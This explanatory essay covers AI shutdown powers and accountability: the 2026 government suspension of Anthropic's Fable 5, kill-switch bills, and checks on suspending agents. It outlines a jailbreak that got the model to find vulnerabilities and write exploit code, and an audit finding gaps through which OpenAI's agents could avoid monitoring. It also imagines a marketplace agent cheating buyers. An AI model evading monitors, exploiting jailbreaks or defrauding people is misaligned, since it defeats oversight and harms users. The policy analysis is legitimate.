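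The assessment was also voluntary. Each company could withdraw without explanation before approving the release of its private information, and could ask for redactions. METR says that concern for its relationships with the companies affected some of its judgements, including decisions to leave out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor particularly relevant. METR still had the final say over the public report, and it saw the models' unedited reasoning, which few outsiders get to see.

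An operator may also need its agents in order to stop them. Facebook had a comparable problem, without any AI, in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command cut its data centres off from the internet. The failure also disabled the internal tools engineers needed to fix it, so they had to go to the data centres in person, and the outage lasted about six hours. If agents manage a cloud company's credentials, repairs and alerts, withdrawing the model they run on could leave staff without the tools to finish shutting the agents down.

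The program that carries out a stop should therefore be small enough for people to read in full, and the agents it governs should have no permission to change it. Operators should also run some drills with their own agents switched off, so that staff learn before an emergency which of their tools stop working.

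## Who can command the operator, and who can hold it to account

Governments can give orders to the operators who can switch agents off. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July.

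### The Fable 5 suspension

The two products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Shortly before the order, the government learned that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

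*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Trump administration feared hostile actors could use such a method, known as a jailbreak, to get past the safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible worry about a group linked to China, citing only anonymous sources. The administration presented the order as temporary. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that it hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so Fable could go back on sale (InfoQ, 2026).

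Anthropic complied with the order but thought it was unjustified. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which defenders do every day with other models. It argued that no company can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

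Anthropic's later tests support the claim that the jailbreak was minor. Every model it tested, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the tests show only that this use of the jailbreak added nothing new. Officials had just learned that someone could get round part of the barrier between the public and a model that Anthropic considered better at hacking than any other. Three days after release, they could reasonably worry that other uses of the same method might be more dangerous. Withholding the details was harder to defend, because it delayed a fix.

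The order also affected far more people than it targeted. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. If foreign nationals controlled 33 of the 333 agents that one provider serves in the imaginary marketplace, and the provider could not tell which, a similar order would force it to stop the other 300 as well.

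Agents make access restrictions based on nationality harder to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that these restrictions can apply to an autonomous agent or internal tool that calls the model without anyone logging in. An agent has no nationality, so someone would have to find out who instructs it and who can read its output. A provider could avoid a blanket shutdown by collecting proof of nationality in advance, but it would then hold identity documents for a huge number of people in case the government ever asked.

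Anthropic had already required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks and stop attacks. Such records permit a narrower response, because a company can look for the accounts that used a particular technique and suspend only those. Anthropic admitted that the rule had real drawbacks for its relations with customers. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it added privacy safeguards for business users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

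In this case the state could command the operator, at least within its own borders. Wilful violations of American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, which helps explain why Anthropic obeyed the order at once even though it thought the order was a mistake. But the government could not disable the models itself and relied on Anthropic's staff to do it. It also had no such power over Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities.

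The government allowed Mythos 5 back on 26 June for selected American organisations, more than 100 according to Bove, and lifted the controls on both models four days later. The Next Web reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials early access to new models and computing power for their research. A new filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

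Most of these commitments are sensible, but Anthropic negotiated them while its best product was off the market. A government that can suspend a model has the same bargaining power over its developer as a cloud company has over a customer. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Without published reasons for the June order, outsiders can't tell whether that dispute played a part in it.

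### Laws and bills

The June order relied on powers that Congress created mainly to control exports of goods and technology. Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's usual authority for such controls, exempts most decisions made under it from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but the suspension may end before a judge rules.

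Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more explicit power to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. Before issuing an order, it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. It must normally state its grounds and allow at least ten working days for a reply, but it can act without waiting in an emergency. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order could make the provider stop serving users in the EU, but it could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that others had already downloaded.

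In the United States, the most detailed proposal is H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The text published by Lieu's office, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. It would cover companies that offered such a system to others and, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year, so these thresholds could change.

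Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend specific accounts and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the secretary could order any proportionate action once they had consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would keep the model's weights and records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would then verify the company's compliance and report to Congress.

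The power to order a shutdown depends on what counts as a covered incident. The definition includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. It also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. Read literally, it could cover the cheating seller if the seller's firm never meant it to cheat. The requirement that an order be proportionate is the main protection against shutting down a model for something so small.

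In another respect the definition is narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face intrusion may not qualify, since it began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The act's published text is dated eight days before OpenAI announced its part in the intrusion, which may explain the gap. The act would probably not have authorised the Fable order either, because the Amazon researchers' report described a weakness, not an incident of the kinds the act lists. The act also would not stop a government from avoiding its procedure by using export controls.

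That procedure favours speed. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would remain in force throughout, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the court would have no deadline to rule.

Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would lose about 15 days' revenue for each day of defiance. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose about 15 percent of one day's revenue, and might decide to pay. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the $20 million penalty. But the secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney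 General, who could ask a court to compel the company to obey.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the next Congress. Those majorities are too small to override a veto without Republican votes. Before the elections, President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). However, AI is one of the few policy areas with support from both parties.

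Two other bills have the title AI Emergency Button Act. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one, and that Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, introduced the other in the House eight days later. Neither has become law. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have a federal institute write standards for controlling agents.

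American states have concentrated on disclosure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. California's replacement law requires these developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require audits and incident reports, according to the German technology magazine Digital Magazin.

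Politicians also disagree about who should control the kill switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* quotes Republican senator John Kennedy as saying, "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch." He would leave it to the companies that own the models. Under Lieu's bill, companies would keep the switch, but an official could order them to use it. Digital Magazin raises another objection, that companies may neglect their own controls if they expect an agency to step in. ITPro cites a July survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

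### What accountability costs in speed

People who trust operators with the final sanction and people who fear it can both support checks on its use. A check could delay shutting down an agent while it does more harm, but most checks need not cause a delay, because they can happen long before the shutdown or after it.

| Check | What it does | Delay before a stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
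| Published rules | Tell customers in advance what can get them cut off | None | The operator writes them and can keep them vague |
| Notice and reasons | Let the customer answer or correct a mistake | None if they arrive with the stop; days if they must come first | Advance warning gives a dishonest owner time to move the agent |
| Appeal and restoration | Reverse a wrongful stop | None if the stop stays in force | The customer loses business while waiting |
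| Approval by several people | Prevents one person from misusing the switch | Minutes to hours | Colleagues may approve out of habit |
| Outside audit | Finds faults that no single case reveals | None, but results take weeks or months | The operator may control access and publication |
| Courts | Can order restoration or compensation | None, unless the law requires a court order first | Slow and expensive, especially for small firms |

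Rules are easiest for operators to write before anyone needs them. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack would take and how easily someone could find it. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the government definite criteria to argue about in June. But the companies drafting it sell the models whose jailbreaks it would score, so somebody else should be able to check the scores.

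A published rule can still leave an operator plenty of discretion. In autumn 2026 Anthropic announced that, from 12 November, users who persistently abused Claude could lose their accounts. The notice gave users time to adapt, but they could not know in advance what the company would treat as abuse rather than bad temper.

Giving reasons takes little time if the operator sends them with the stop. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer for illegal content or for breaking their terms. Larger online platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months after the decision, and may not use software alone to decide them. A user can also go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind either side. An honest seller that earns $50 an hour around the clock would lose $108,000 if it were stopped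 for those 90 days, so an appeal has to be much faster to be useful.

Requiring several people to approve a stop is the only internal check that can delay it. Suppose an operator has three people on call, each with an independent 80 percent chance of answering within five minutes. The chance of getting approval in that time depends on how many of them must approve.

| Approval needed | Chance within five minutes |
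|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.2% |
| Any two of the three | 89.6% |
| Two particular people | 64% |

A sensible rule would let any one person stop a single agent briefly, but require two people to make the stop permanent or extend it to a whole firm. Withdrawing a model from thousands of customers should require two people from the start, unless lives are in danger.

Requiring two people to approve any use of the off switch also protects against outsiders. Digital Magazin describes a flaw that the security firm Jakkaru found in March 2026 in small solar-power converters made by AP Systems. An attacker could have used it to disconnect tens of thousands of the devices at once. A central off switch for agents would also attract attackers, and one who stole a single employee's credentials could do much less damage if the system required a second person's approval.

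Courts are the most independent of these checks, but they rarely act in time. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, in January 2021, saying that it had failed to remove violent posts. Parler sued the next day, and ten days later a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. That was quick for a lawsuit, but Parler was offline the whole time and did not fully return until February, with a different host. A court can decide who was right and award compensation, but it can seldom act fast enough to save a small firm that needs its agents back the same day.

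### Auditing OpenAI's monitoring

AI companies have been readier to offer outside audits than any other check, and a review at OpenAI shows what such audits can achieve. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The review was separate from the two organisations' investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

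METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system that could have let agents avoid monitoring or get around restrictions. It also estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The rest was outside the system.

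The monitor may miss some misconduct in eligible traffic. If it detected 90 percent of the misconduct there, and misconduct was equally common in all traffic, it would detect between 68 and 85 percent overall. The figure would be lower if agents behaved worse in unmonitored traffic. The audit was useful to the public because outsiders could not have worked out even this rough range from OpenAI's own descriptions of its monitoring.

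OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The review therefore worked better as a service to OpenAI than as a means of holding it to account. This was partly by design, since the evaluators did not intend the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. A company is also more likely to show outsiders its worst problems if it knows they won't publish everything, and AI companies worry that evaluators could pass secrets to competitors. But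 readers of the summary can't tell whether the material OpenAI removed was a trade secret or something embarrassing.

Other audits have had better terms. When Anthropic asked METR to assess its argument that its models posed little risk of sabotage, it shared both the complete and the redacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also kept the final say over publication of its industry-wide risk report.

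In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. That would help them investigate more thoroughly, but in the summer pilot, the main limits on accountability were restrictions on what evaluators could publish. An auditor should at least be able to say how many passages the company removed and whether any of the removals changed the conclusions. It should also return to test the fixes.

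Audits don't delay a stop, but their findings go out of date quickly. The researchers spent three weeks at OpenAI, and the public summary came out ten weeks later. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so the percentages were three months old by October. A government can use an audit this slow to judge whether an operator's controls are generally sound, but it comes too late to help a seller that the operator has just suspended.

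### A procedure for suspending a seller

The imaginary marketplace could combine the faster checks in a three-step procedure. Suppose several buyers complain that one agent has taken their money and delivered nothing.

1. **Immediately:** One employee on call, or an automatic monitor, blocks the agent from taking new orders for up to 24 hours. The marketplace tells the firm which orders are in dispute and saves the logs. The agent can still deliver reports and refund buyers.
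2. **Within 24 hours:** Two employees who played no part in the suspension read the complaints, the logs and the firm's reply. They restore the agent or extend the suspension and give written reasons. If they do neither in time, the suspension ends automatically.
3. **Within seven days:** If the firm appeals, an arbitrator who works for neither side reviews the decision. The arbitrator can restore the agent and make the marketplace pay for lost business.

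The first step should require little evidence. The cheat takes $600 an hour from buyers, while an honest agent loses $50 for each hour of suspension. If *p* is the chance that the agent is cheating, suspending it does less harm than waiting when

600*p* > 50(1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above about 7.7 percent. A monitor that raised ten false alarms a day and caught one real cheat would be right about 9 percent of the time, just enough to justify a short suspension. But ten honest sellers a day would pay for the marketplace's mistakes. The marketplace should compensate them, which would also give it a reason to clear them quickly.

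A longer suspension needs better evidence. By the second step, the firm has had a chance to produce delivery records, so the marketplace can fairly judge whether the agent probably cheated. The suspension would also expire automatically, so a marketplace that ignored its own deadline would lose the power to keep the seller out. Under Lieu's bill, by contrast, an official who ignores an appeal wins it. A seven-day suspension would cost an honest seller $8,400, so an appeal would be worthwhile even if the arbitrator charged several hundred dollars.

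The cloud company and the model provider should normally wait for the marketplace's written decision before closing the firm's accounts, because the marketplace knows more about the fraud. They could act sooner if they had their own evidence that the agent was attacking computers or putting people in danger.

Because the standard of evidence is so low, a competitor's agents could file false complaints to keep a seller out during its busiest week, and winning an appeal afterwards might not bring the customers back. To discourage this, the marketplace could accept complaints only from buyers who had paid, and take a deposit that they would lose for lying. The marketplace could also misuse the first step by suspending the same agent again every time the 24 hours ran out, so each suspension should require new evidence.

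Other failures would be harder to fix. An agent that can empty a bank account in ten seconds will have finished before anyone suspends it, so the marketplace would have to limit payments in advance. If hospitals depend on the agent, stopping its new orders for even one day could be dangerous, so somebody would need to take over its work first. An agent that runs on its owner's computer can leave the marketplace and cheat people elsewhere. An arbitrator who relies on the marketplace for future cases may hesitate to rule against it, so both sides should choose the arbitrator from a list that someone else maintains.

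The procedure would help least against an order like the one Anthropic received in June. If a government told the model provider to cut off a group of agents without explaining why, the provider would have no reasons to pass on. An arbitrator appointed under the marketplace's rules could not see the evidence or overrule the state. The provider could tell its customers that it was acting under orders, if the law allowed that, and keep their data ready to restore. Only a court or a legislature could make the government justify the order, and the agents would stay off while they considered it.
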